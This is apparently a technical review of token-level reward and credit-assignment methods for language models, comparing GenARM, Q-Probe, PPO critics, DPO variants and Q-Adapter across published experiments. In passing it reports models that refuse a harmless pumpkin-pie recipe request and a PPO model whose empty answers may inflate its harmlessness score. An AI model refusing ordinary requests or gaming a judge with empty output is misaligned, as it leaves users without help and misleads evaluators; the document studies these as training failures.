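Xu and colleagues prove that log π_r can represent the preferences of any scalar reward model, and conclude that GenARM can steer a base model to any distribution that RLHF can reach. Their proof uses one normalising constant per prompt, over whole responses, but generation normalises at every token, which in general gives a different distribution. The difference may be smaller in practice, since π_r starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model and probably keeps much of its ability to predict the next token.

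GenARM and DPO performed about equally well in the GenARM paper's tests. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model and 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 chose GenARM's response 48.0% of the time and DPO's 45.1%, and the rest were ties. Counting ties as half gives GenARM 51.4%, which is within one standard error (nearly 3 points) of an even split.

The more useful result is that a π_r with 7 billion parameters can guide a much larger model, the open 70-billion-parameter Tulu2-70B. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of responses to 805 prompts, this guidance recovered more than 70% of the improvement from applying DPO to the 70-billion-parameter model itself, with the smallest Tulu2 model as the opponent. With GPT-4 as the opponent, it recovered about 50%, or just over 60% after a correction for length. *UniARM* (2026) trains a single token-level reward model of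 the same kind for several objectives, whereas GenARM trains one per objective.

### Whole candidates and pairs of small models

*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) scores only complete responses, so it needs no prefix values, which estimate how an unfinished response will turn out. The base model generates k responses, and a linear function of the model's internal representation scores each one. The method then samples the response to return from a softmax over the scores divided by β. As k grows, this procedure approaches the optimal KL-penalised policy for those scores.

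The method needs a large enough k. In the two-token example, the optimal policy writes "ac" 71% of the time, while this method writes it 39% of the time at k = 2 and 53% at k = 4. Training takes seconds, compared with several hours for LoRA. Li, Jelassi and colleagues report win rates 6% higher than those of DPO and an offline form of PPO, with GPT-4 as judge, and a further 4% gain from applying the method to a model already fine-tuned on preferences.

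Proxy tuning gets its residual from two small models, one tuned and one not. As *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains, it adds the difference between their logits to a large model's logits to estimate how tuning would have changed the large model. Apart from a constant, this difference is the log-ratio of the two small models' probabilities. If the small model was tuned with DPO or RLHF, β times the log-ratio is the tuned model's implicit reward. Applying the log-ratio to a larger model is exact only if the small and large base models would continue the text in the same way.

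The same paper applied the method byte by byte to Llama-3.1-8B, using a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 models. The combination consistently beat both the large base model and the small tuned model. *LLMdoctor* (2026) also starts from a log-ratio, in this case between a "positive" and a "negative" variant of the model being steered. It uses the result as token rewards to train a separate guiding model.

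### What each token costs

Unlike fine-tuning with PPO or DPO, every method in this section either needs an additional network during generation or has to generate more text.

| Method | Value it uses | Additional work in use |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding, token by token | Expected | The prefix scorer, at every token |
| Controlled Decoding, blockwise | Expected | K continuations of every block, each scored |
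| Value Augmented Sampling | Expected | The value network, for k candidates per token |
| Q♯ | Soft-optimal | A small value network, for 20 candidates in one pass |
| GenARM | Soft-optimal for the reward alone | The token-level reward model, once per token |
| Q-Probe | Score of the whole response | k complete responses |
| Proxy tuning | Log-ratio | Two small models, once per token |

The added computation depends mostly on the size of the value network. By Han and colleagues' formula, guided generation at k = 20 takes 21 times the computation of the language model alone if the value network is as large as the language model. It takes about 4 times as much if a value network with 1 billion parameters guides a language model with 7 billion. In the chat task, such a pair won against the unguided model 68% of the time, though it did worse than one with a larger value network.

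Q♯ processes all 20 candidates together, using a mask to keep them from influencing one another. This is much faster than 20 separate passes, although it doesn't reduce the arithmetic per candidate. Q♯ also estimates the values more accurately than a network that outputs one for every token in the vocabulary at once, by about a point on both sets of problems. Han and colleagues also had trouble training such a network. Q-Adapter uses one, which helps limit it to two passes per token.

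GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens on one graphics card, using a language model and a reward model with 7 billion parameters each. Running two models of equal size takes roughly twice the computation of running one, but a 7-billion-parameter reward model adds only about a tenth to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter language model.

Fine-tuning requires computation once, while guidance adds computation to every token, so heavy use favours fine-tuning wherever it is possible. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) points to two reasons to use guidance anyway. Fine-tuning can make a model forget, and the weights of proprietary models aren't available. Han and colleagues tested the second case with GPT-3.5. A value network with 1 billion parameters raised GPT-3.5's success rate at calling a home-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5%, using only the five most likely tokens that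 OpenAI's interface returned at each step.

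## Whether residual values improve credit assignment

A residual Q-function gives every token a number, so it seems well suited to identifying which tokens contributed to a response's score. The argument for using it this way depends on four claims.

1. A score for a whole response gives no signal before the last token.
2. The residual advantage, Q̂ − V̂, gives a signal at every token.
3. That signal tracks how much each token really contributed.
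4. A denser signal makes learning better or cheaper.

No experiment is needed to confirm that Q̂ − V̂ exists for every token. The other claims are less certain, and a two-token response is enough to raise a problem for the one about whole-response scores.

### When only the first token matters

The base model again chooses a or b, and then c or d, with probability 0.5 each time, and α₀ = β = γ = 1. This time the score is 2 for both responses that begin with a and 0 for both that begin with b. Only the first token affects the score, but the score comes after the second.

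The residual value is log(0.5e² + 0.5e²) = 2 after a and 0 after b. At the start it is log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.434. The residual advantage is therefore 0.566 for a, −1.434 for b and 0 for any token in the second position, so all the credit goes to the first token.

The main objection is that this calculation needed only the scalar score and the base model. A developer with a reward model could compute the same values, and a critic that had learned them exactly would give the same advantages. PPO's critic usually estimates the value under the current policy instead, but this hardly changes the result. Before training, the policy is still the base model, and that value is 1 at the start, 2 after a and 0 after b. The table also includes a method that, like GRPO, has no critic and subtracts the average score.

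| Token | Reward on writing it | Weight without a critic | Advantage from an exact critic | Residual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.566 |
| b | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.434 |
| c or d after a | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| c or d after b | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A softmax depends only on the gap between a and b, and that gap is 2 in each of the last three columns.

So the training signal for the first token doesn't have to come late, even though the reward does. Even without a critic, a and b get suitable weights, but the second token also gets a weight, although it didn't affect the reward. As in the Sydney example, the resulting updates to the second token cancel over many samples, so leaving out the critic adds noise but doesn't change the answer.

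Any gain from the residual form must therefore come from estimating values more accurately. A critic learns its values from sampled scores, while Q-Adapter learns Q̂ from comparisons. If critics are usually accurate, the residual form can improve credit assignment only a little.

### How accurate PPO's critics are

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) checked critics on mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At each step of a solution, the researchers had the model continue 256 times and treated the share of right answers, a Monte Carlo estimate, as the true value. This is possible because a program can return to any point in a text by feeding the text up to that point back into the model.

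Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and tested whether a critic could pick the one with the highest true value. The critic of a 7-billion-parameter model did little better than chance for most of training, even though their critics did well on the standard measure, explained variance. This is the share of the variation in final outcomes that a critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. The critic was also less accurate late in a solution than early on. The researchers suspect that early steps resemble the training data, which lets the critic rely on memory.

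A critic can explain most of the variance in outcomes and still fail to rank the possible next steps. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that identifies the type of problem and predicts 0.95 or 0.05 at every token has an explained variance of 0.81. But credit assignment depends entirely on how the predictions change within a response, and these never change, so the critic can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

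Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found almost this pattern, which they called value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics and estimated true values at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The true values often jumped from one point to the next while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

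They trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. With γ = λ = 1 and a reward only at the end, every token in a response has the same target, the final score R. If vₜ is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction over the response, then

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the response. Suppose a response succeeds, and the true chance of success was 0.5 during its first half and 1 during its second. Predicting those true values gives a loss of 0.125, while predicting 0.75 throughout gives 0.0625. The true values would still have the lower loss when averaged over all possible continuations, because half of those that start in the first half would fail. But a critic is trained on most long prefixes only once, so it rarely gets both a success and a failure from the same prefix.

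Li, Yan and colleagues also point out that neighbouring prefixes differ by one token and produce nearly the same update, which makes the critic's predictions for them more alike. Their method, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth near the end of very long ones. At those three points the critic's squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. SP³O averaged 45.6% accuracy on seven mathematics tests, compared with 37.6% for ordinary PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model the gain over PPO was only 2 points, from 48.5% to 50.5%.

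The placement of the three points mattered a great deal. Three random points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random points remove just as many terms from the loss, so a smaller variance penalty can't be the whole explanation.

Other recent work suggests that a critic's quality depends heavily on how developers train it. In *T1* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks in a computer terminal, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11 in runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. A value of −39 means that the variance of the prediction errors was 40 times that of the outcomes. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports much higher explained variance for models that use tools, rising during PPO from 0.52 to 0.79 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.48 to 0.76 at 3 billion. According to *EVPO* (2026), the sign of the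 explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts. Extra information can also improve a critic. In *Le Critique* (2026), a critic with privileged information explained more of the variance than an ordinary one in every environment.

The review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two further causes of failure, both identified in work on the VC-PPO method. Developers often start the critic from the reward model, which biases its first predictions. The discount in generalised advantage estimation also keeps most of the final reward from reaching early tokens. At the usual λ = 0.95, a reward 200 tokens ahead is reduced to about 0.004% of its value, so an early token's weight consists almost entirely of changes in the critic's predictions. If those predictions are flat, the early token gets almost no signal, and the claim that a whole-response score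 gives nothing before the end becomes nearly true in practice.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with the average result of nine continuations from each reasoning step and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, their method matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates. Each update was up to 5 times slower because of the extra continuations, but total time still fell by a factor of 3.0. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it needed 2.8 times fewer updates, each up to 2 times slower, and total time fell by a factor of 1.5. This is good evidence that accurate credit speeds up learning, but the credit came from the scalar reward, and all these results concern tasks with checkable outcomes. A preference score reflects tone, length and many other qualities at once, which might make it easier or harder for a critic to predict.

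### Comparisons also give one signal per response

Critics could assign credit better, but a residual Q-function has a credit-assignment problem too. It outputs a number for every token, but each training example shows only which of two whole responses someone preferred. With γ = 1 and no L2 penalty, the loss for Q-Adapter and DPO depends only on the two responses' total log-probabilities. Each update therefore gives every token of the preferred response the same positive weight and every token of the rejected one the same negative weight.

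Suppose the only comparison in the example above is "ac" over "bd". Starting from the base model, the first update correctly raises the logit of a and lowers that of b. If each logit can change freely, the update also raises the logit of c after a by half as much as that of a, although c contributed nothing. A second comparison, "ad" over "bc", would cancel this. DPO, like GRPO, removes wrong credit only when the data contain enough contrasts.

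Some preference pairs already contain the contrast needed for credit assignment. In the pair about Canberra and Sydney, the five shared words cancel, and the probability of the full stop can hardly change because the base model is already certain to write it, so only the choice of city remains. Two answers that differ from the first word onwards don't isolate a single choice in this way.

Q-Adapter's values are always consistent with its implied reward, but this doesn't improve credit assignment when that reward is wrong. For example, training Q-Adapter only on a preference for "ac" over "bd" makes its implied reward wrongly favour c after a.

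More preference data would help, but even complete data wouldn't determine the reward of each token. The advantage, Q̂ − V̂, is therefore a better measure of a token's credit in a Q-Adapter than the implied reward r₂. In the Canberra example, the L2 penalty gave the full stop as much implied reward as the city, but the full stop's advantage is 0 if the base model is certain to write it.

### Colouring the tokens of a summary

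Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues directly examined how a model trained on comparisons of whole responses assigns credit to individual tokens. They used DPO's implicit reward, which equals the residual advantage when α₀ = β and γ = 1. Their example was a Reddit post by someone who had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. They took a correct summary of the post and made a second version with two errors, an offer of 250,000 and a "management position". Then they coloured each token by its implicit reward.

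Both errors were visible in the colours, even though the second came after the first, and the other tokens kept similar values. This result is promising because the model was trained only on comparisons of whole summaries, and it supports the claim that the signal tracks each token's contribution.

This is still a qualitative test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with one representative example in the paper and more in its appendix. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues ask for larger studies. The signal may also be a response to surprise rather than error. A salary of 250,000 is both false and very surprising after a post that mentions 38,000, and log-ratios can be large and erratic for words that a model hardly ever writes. Inserting true details that are equally unlikely would test which explanation is right.

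The implicit reward also shows faults better than merits. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token's implicit reward can't exceed −β log π₁. If the base model already writes "Canberra" 99% of the time, the most credit the word can get is about 0.01β, while the penalty for "Sydney" has no limit. This makes sense for training, because a model has little to learn about a word it already gets right, but it makes the implicit reward less useful for finding which words made an answer good.

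### Training again on the token rewards

If the implicit reward contains information about tokens, a second round of training could use it. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) lists several methods that reuse DPO's implicit reward. Reinforced Token Optimization, by Zhong and colleagues, uses it in PPO. Yuan and colleagues, and later Cui and colleagues with PRIME, use implicit rewards as feedback on the steps of a solution.

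In theory, such rewards make the critic's task easy. If PPO uses the token rewards 0.566, −1.434 and 0 from the example, with the same KL penalty, V̂ becomes zero in every state. Each token is then rewarded immediately for its own effect, and the critic's correct prediction under the best policy is always zero. But exact residual advantages would also make the training unnecessary. Each one equals β times the log-ratio of the best policy to the base model, so a developer who had them could sample from the best policy directly. Training on them is useful only if they are approximate or if a different model will learn from them.

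Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, use approximate residual values to improve DPO. They first train a model with ordinary DPO and compute its implicit reward r̂ for each token. Then they run DPO again and multiply each token's log-ratio by 1 + αr̂ in the preferred response and by 1 − αr̂ in the rejected one. At α = 0.5, a token in the preferred response with r̂ = −0.4 gets a weight of 0.8, so the second model learns less from a token to which the first model gave a negative reward.

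With unequal weights, the values at intermediate states no longer cancel as they do in the telescoping sum that made DPO exact. Zhu and colleagues argue that they can drop these values because they don't depend on the policy and the sigmoid preserves order. This is correct for a single pair. When people disagree, however, a specific gap between the two responses' scores minimizes the loss, and dropping part of that gap changes the solution. Zhao and colleagues face the same problem and describe their version of the loss as an approximation.

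Se-DPO computes token weights during training, so it doesn't need a finished DPO model. Each weight depends on the size of the current implicit reward and the entropy of the base model at that position. The reasoning is that a large implicit reward carries more information but is less reliable where the base model was uncertain. A tiny network learns to combine reward size and entropy, and the weights in each response average 1. Training took about 7% longer than with DPO.

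Both papers use prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model being trained writes five answers to each prompt, and one of two automatic rankers, PairRM or ArmoRM, chooses the best and the worst. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and then on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts from real users. "Fixed credit" is Se-DPO with the weights frozen early in training.

| Model and ranker | DPO | Fixed credit | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
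|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 30.4 | 42.3 / 31.2 | 43.9 / 34.3 | 47.2 / 42.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 36.2 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 42.5 / 40.5 | 50.6 / 43.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 23.2 | 30.1 / 23.8 | 35.8 / 25.4 | 34.2 / 28.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 26.4 | 41.2 / 27.3 | 43.0 / 30.7 | 44.4 / 29.6 |

Longer answers don't fully explain Se-DPO's large gains on the 8-billion-parameter model. With ArmoRM, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 47.4%, against 38.2% for DPO. On MT-Bench, however, Se-DPO scored 7.4 with PairRM and 6.9 with ArmoRM, below both DPO (8.0 and 8.2) and the starting model (7.9). The PairRM version did very well on writing but scored only 3.9 out of 10 on mathematics. The DPO and TGDPO figures match those in the earlier paper to the decimal, so Zhao and colleagues probably copied them from it. If so, small differences between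 the two teams' set-ups could account for part of the gain.

If token credit were what mattered, I would expect better credit to produce better models, but one of the *TGDPO* experiments suggests otherwise.

Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models, a good one with win rates of 41.7% and 30.4% and a much weaker one with 34.8% and 26.7%. The models trained on these rewards performed almost equally well, with win rates of 43.9% and 34.3% using the better rewards and 42.8% and 34.3% using the weaker ones. Zhu and colleagues describe this as robustness. The two DPO models may have ranked tokens similarly, or the gain may depend little on whether credit goes to the right tokens.

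When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, TGDPO kept its full gain, while DPO dropped to 30.7% and 17.9%, roughly the model's level before training. A weighting that only limits overtraining could also produce this result.

The two methods even weight some tokens in opposite ways. If a word in the preferred response has a large negative implicit reward, TGDPO gives it less weight than a neutral word. The formula behind Se-DPO ignores the sign and gives it more weight, which pushes up the probability of a word that the implicit reward scores as bad. Both methods beat DPO on these two benchmarks, so their higher win rates don't show which one assigns credit correctly.

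The signal also changes during training. Zhao and colleagues compared the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in a Se-DPO run with the top 20% at the end, and only 33.6% were the same, compared with 20% expected by chance. They attribute an earlier finding, that the implicit reward overrates punctuation and line breaks, to measuring the reward too early. When they fixed the weights after about 4% of training, the AlpacaEval 2 score was only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than DPO's, so token credit from a barely trained model seems to help little.

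### Token credit from a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model also contains information about individual tokens, and several methods extract it without a residual Q-function. Chan and colleagues (2024) use attention, the weights a network gives to earlier tokens, to spread the score over the response. RED scores each prefix and credits each token with the change in score it causes. Using these changes as rewards in PPO is a form of potential-based shaping, so the best policy stays the same even if the prefix scores are poor. Poor scores can still slow learning, and a standard reward model's scores for unfinished text are not valid.

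Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, avoid scoring prefixes. Their method, DATC, works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and GRPO gives each one its usual weight A, positive if the response beat the group's average and negative if it didn't.
2. One backward pass through the frozen reward model gives the gradient of the score with respect to each token's input.
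3. From this gradient and the policy's probabilities, the program estimates dₜ, the rate at which the score would rise if the policy made token t more likely.
4. Each token then gets the weight A · T · softmax(A dₜ/τ), where T is the number of tokens and τ controls how unequal the weights can be.

Each token's weight has the same sign as A, and the weights average to A over the response. In a good response, most of the reinforcement goes to tokens with a high dₜ, and in a bad one, most of the suppression goes to tokens with a low dₜ. The estimate is only local, because it treats the score as a linear function of each token's input and holds the rest of the response fixed. A token whose effect depends on what the model writes next may therefore get the wrong credit.

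Hu and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-14B-Base after light supervised fine-tuning, using the same training settings for each. The table gives win rates in per cent. P2T also uses reward-model gradients, but it uses them to estimate the effect of replacing a token.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 |
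| RED | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 32.6 | 27.0 |

The last row is the most informative because moving the same weights to random positions within each response eliminated the whole gain. This control rules out that unequal weights help wherever they fall. Running it on TGDPO would show whether that method's insensitivity to the quality of the token rewards is a strength or a sign of a problem. RED's poor result deserves more caution because it comes from a competing team's experiment.

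DATC's gains were smaller elsewhere. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, it raised AlpacaEval from 72.8% to 73.7% and Arena-Hard from 73.6% to 74.9%, which is within the variation between its three runs. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the two scores from 21.6% to 27.1% and from 8.4% to 9.4%, respectively. The method increased GPU time by 5.7% to 9.1%. A developer who already has a reward model can therefore get useful token credit from it with little extra GPU time, without training a residual Q-function.

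### Checking credit against the truth

Win rates test credit assignment only indirectly, yet Zhu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all rely mainly on them. Hu and colleagues also show a few excerpts in which the heavily weighted words look sensible, such as "water" in an answer that lists "Tap water" among the things that support wildlife in the Amazon. The coloured summaries come closer to a direct test because the positions of the errors are known, but they don't provide an error rate.

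The test from *VinePPO* would suit a residual Q-function. A researcher could sample five next steps from the same point, have the base model finish each one many times, and score the results with a reward model. With α₀ = β and γ = 1, those scores give the true residual value of each step, and the researcher could check how often Q̂ ranks the best step first. The scores would have to come from a separate reward model, since Q̂ is always consistent with the reward it implies. Some of the disagreement between Q̂ and the scores would then come from differences between the two rewards rather than faulty credit assignment. Testing PPO's critic the same way would show which estimate is better.

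Human labels that mark the errors in a response would measure something slightly different from the advantage. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Sorry, it is Canberra." and people score this as highly as an answer that was right from the start. If the model almost always corrects itself like this, the true advantage of "Sydney" is close to zero, although every annotator would mark it as a mistake.

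## Experiments that compare Q-Adapter with reward-model training and DPO

Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test Q-Adapter's credit assignment in either of these ways. They measured how much of its old ability a customised model keeps and how often a judge prefers its answers. Both can improve for reasons unrelated to which tokens get the credit, so the results help show whether Q-Adapter is a good way to customise a model but provide little evidence about why it works.

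### Four domains, five methods

In the version presented at ICLR 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The new preferences come from the Domain-Specific Preference dataset (DSP), which sorts instructions from a general training set of 52,000 examples into four domains (academy, business, entertainment and literature) and has answers in the style of each. *BAPO* (2024), another method for personalising a model with less forgetting, uses the same dataset and treats the answer in the wanted style as preferred and the answers in the other styles as rejected. A rejected answer in these pairs may still be what a reader in another domain would want.

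For each domain, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained one model with each of five methods. Supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred responses. Replay also trained on the base model's own answers to the same prompts, to help preserve its original behaviour. DPO and Q-Adapter learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. Every method trained LoRA weights on the same base model.

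Five benchmarks measured the abilities the models had kept after customisation: MMLU, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and IFEval. IFEval has more than 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing over 800 words. The table gives the scores of the models customised for the academy domain.

| Benchmark | Base model | Q-Adapter | Supervised fine-tuning | Replay | DPO | PPO |
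|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.68 | 66.40 | 63.49 | 63.85 | 62.11 | 65.93 |
| MMLU-Pro | 37.43 | 36.37 | 30.98 | 34.07 | 32.71 | 34.60 |
| GSM8K | 84.46 | 77.86 | 71.65 | 75.51 | 72.93 | 72.18 |
| BBH | 48.89 | 47.34 | 42.63 | 46.42 | 45.77 | 47.23 |
| IFEval | 79.19 | 68.14 | 60.60 | 65.94 | 63.66 | 65.93 |

Q-Adapter retained the most prior ability, with the best score in 19 of 20 comparisons across five benchmarks and four domains. The exception was BBH in the business domain, where replay and supervised fine-tuning scored higher by 0.2 points or less. Q-Adapter still lost about 1 point on MMLU, 6 to 7 on GSM8K and 8 to 12 on IFEval, depending on the domain.

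Some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Q-Adapter's lead of 4.9 points over DPO in academy is about three standard errors of the difference, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone. Its lead of 0.16 points over replay in literature is well within one standard error. This calculation covers only the choice of questions. Training runs of the same method can also differ, and Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs or confidence intervals, so the size of that variation is unknown.

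The consistency across domains partly makes up for this. Four separately trained Q-Adapters scored between 66.3 and 66.8 on MMLU, while the four DPO models scored between 59.8 and 62.9, a pattern that one lucky run would not produce.

The Q-Adapter paper also tracks MMLU scores during training in the academy domain. The scores for DPO and replay dropped noticeably as training went on, while Q-Adapter's stayed fairly level. Win rates for the same checkpoints would help show whether DPO had learned most of the new style before its MMLU score fell. If it had, a developer could simply stop training earlier.

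### How well the models learned the new preference

GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the supervised model for the same domain. The prompt named the domain and asked GPT-4o to rank the two answers from that perspective. Because language-model judges tend to favour long answers, the win rates include a statistical correction for length. A win rate of 50% means the model did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

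| Method | Academy | Business | Entertainment | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Adapter | 55.59 | 53.84 | 63.77 | 58.20 |
| Replay | 54.57 | 49.61 | 46.66 | 53.57 |
| DPO | 53.93 | 52.59 | 46.27 | 52.59 |
| PPO | 53.38 | 42.48 | 56.70 | 51.48 |

Q-Adapter came first in every domain, but its lead is convincing mainly in entertainment. In academy, the best and worst methods differ by 2.2 points. The description of the evaluation doesn't give the number of test prompts, but with 500, each win rate would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

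Still, Q-Adapter's first place on both measures is some evidence that it did more than limit changes to the base model. Methods that stay closer to the base model normally keep more of its abilities but learn less of the new preferences. If Q-Adapter had only changed the model less than DPO did, we would expect its win rates to be lower than DPO's, but they were higher.

A few published answers illustrate the difference in style. Asked for a car analogy for the word "transaction", the entertainment Q-Adapter replied in three short sentences about agreeing a price and driving off with the keys. The PPO model wrote a list with seven bold headings, from "Buyer" to "Warranty". Li, Zhang and colleagues remark that the answers from PPO and DPO read more like those of the original Llama model. If that holds in general, both baselines learned rather little of the new style even though they lost several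 points on the benchmarks, which could be a sign of badly chosen settings.

### Helpful first, then harmless

The second experiment gives r₁ and r₂ clearer meanings, with helpfulness as the old preference (r₁) and harmlessness as the new one (r₂). It uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, which has one part about helpful answers and another about harmless ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 on the helpful part with DPO and merged the result into the weights. This new base model scored 66.66 on MMLU and 82.79 on GSM8K, close to the original model's scores. They then customised it on the harmless part with each method.

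GPT-4o again compared the answers with those of a supervised model. The win rates appear only in a chart, but the researchers report that Q-Adapter did well on both, replay was comparable, and DPO was less promising. They left out PPO because they had trouble stabilising its training on the harmless data, so the published version has no reward-model result for this task.

Replay deserves more attention than it gets, because it performed nearly as well as Q-Adapter here without a reward model, a Q-function or a second pass through the network for each token. On GSM8K, averaged over the four DSP domains, it trailed by only 1.6 points. It was weaker at learning the new styles, averaging 51% against supervised fine-tuning, compared with 58% for Q-Adapter. That makes sense, since about half of replay's training data may be answers in the old style.

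One example shows what can go wrong in this kind of training. A user asks how to make a pumpkin pie for Thanksgiving. Q-Adapter gives a recipe, while the DPO model apologises and says it has no information on pumpkin pie. The supervised model asks whether the user wants to make a pumpkin pie or a pie with a pumpkin. Both seem to have learned to avoid answering, even when there is nothing to avoid. (Q-Adapter's recipe has no eggs in it, so its helpfulness has limits too.)

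### The first preprint, where PPO did better

In the first preprint, from July 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues ran both experiments on Llama-3 8B and did get PPO to work on the harmless data. They used GPT-4-turbo to compare each customised model with the helpful base model, so 50% here means no change from the base. The maths and knowledge tests are the multiple-choice test MathQA and reduced versions of GSM8K and MMLU.

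| Measure (%) | Base model | Q-Adapter | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, helpfulness | – | 42.43 | 1.71 | 7.28 | 38.66 |
| Win rate, harmlessness | – | 71.02 | 61.30 | 66.86 | 71.62 |
| MathQA | 39.06 | 34.34 | 19.06 | 22.58 | 32.96 |
| TinyGSM8K | 23.58 | 20.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| TinyMMLU | 55.75 | 50.13 | 32.35 | 29.27 | 45.61 |

PPO and Q-Adapter scored nearly the same on the two preferences. PPO was 0.6 points ahead on harmlessness and 3.8 points behind on helpfulness. With 500 prompts, the helpfulness gap would be little more than one standard error. Q-Adapter's advantage was on the benchmarks, most of all TinyGSM8K.

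DPO and supervised fine-tuning did far worse, with MathQA scores close to the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five options. The DPO model also lost 93% of comparisons on helpfulness. A model this poor has broken down, so outperforming it is weak evidence of Q-Adapter's quality. Three methods scored exactly 0.55 on TinyGSM8K, which looks like the lowest score the estimate can give. If so, none of them solved any of the sampled problems.

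The one preprint experiment in which a reward model came close to Q-Adapter on both preferences has no counterpart in the published version. The most likely reason is a change in the training procedure. In the preprint, PPO started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, as is usual. The published version describes PPO as fine-tuning the base model and mentions no such step. Without it, PPO has to learn the new behaviour entirely from its own samples, which could easily make training less stable.

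In the better PPO run, the model returned an empty answer when asked what happens if you drive a car into the water. A judge may well count an empty answer as harmless, so such answers may have raised the model's harmlessness score. One example can't show how often this happened, but a model that usually gave empty answers could hardly have won 39% of comparisons on helpfulness.

At first sight, PPO does even worse in the preprint's experiments on DSP. On HumanEval, a test of 164 small programming problems, the base model solved 54%. Q-Adapter solved 58% to 62%, depending on the domain, and DPO solved 49% to 54%. PPO solved one problem for the business domain and none for the other three.

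The supervised models from which PPO started solved only 2% to 5% of HumanEval problems. Nearly all of the loss had therefore occurred before PPO began, so PPO's zeros are evidence about the supervised step, not about reward models. The models may not have lost knowledge, since PPO scored slightly above the base model on TinyMMLU in all four domains. HumanEval runs the model's output as a program, so a model that has learned to answer in essay style fails if it puts prose where the code should be.

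Win rates against the base model on DSP appear only in a chart. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe Q-Adapter as very close to supervised fine-tuning, DPO as ahead of the base model in every domain, and PPO as varying by domain. Q-Adapter's lead over supervised fine-tuning is therefore new in the published version, which used a different base model and different settings.

### How good were the baselines?

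The published PPO model for the business domain scored 23.06 on GSM8K, where every other method scored above 70. It scored 13.69 on MMLU-Pro, little better than guessing among ten options, and 10.49 on IFEval. If there was no earlier supervised step to cause this failure, something went wrong in the reward model or the PPO run.

The same model still won 42.48% of its comparisons with supervised fine-tuning, which is odd for a model that fails most of IFEval's simple checks. Perhaps the damage showed mainly on prompts unlike the training data, or perhaps the length correction raised the model's score because its answers had an unusual length. Either way, I now have less trust in the smaller differences in the judge's results.

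Leaving out the business domain gives a better idea of what PPO did when it worked. The table averages the other three.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | Win rate against supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Adapter | 66.5 | 77.7 | 59.2 |
| DPO | 62.4 | 74.4 | 50.9 |
| PPO | 64.4 | 75.0 | 53.9 |

When the domain where PPO failed is excluded, PPO with a reward model beats DPO on all three remaining domains, and Q-Adapter's lead over PPO shrinks to between 2 and 5 points. This exclusion makes PPO look better, and failing in one domain out of four is a real disadvantage for a developer who can't make many attempts. But the failure is evidence about PPO's reliability in this set-up, and it doesn't show that fitting a reward model loses information that a residual Q-function keeps.

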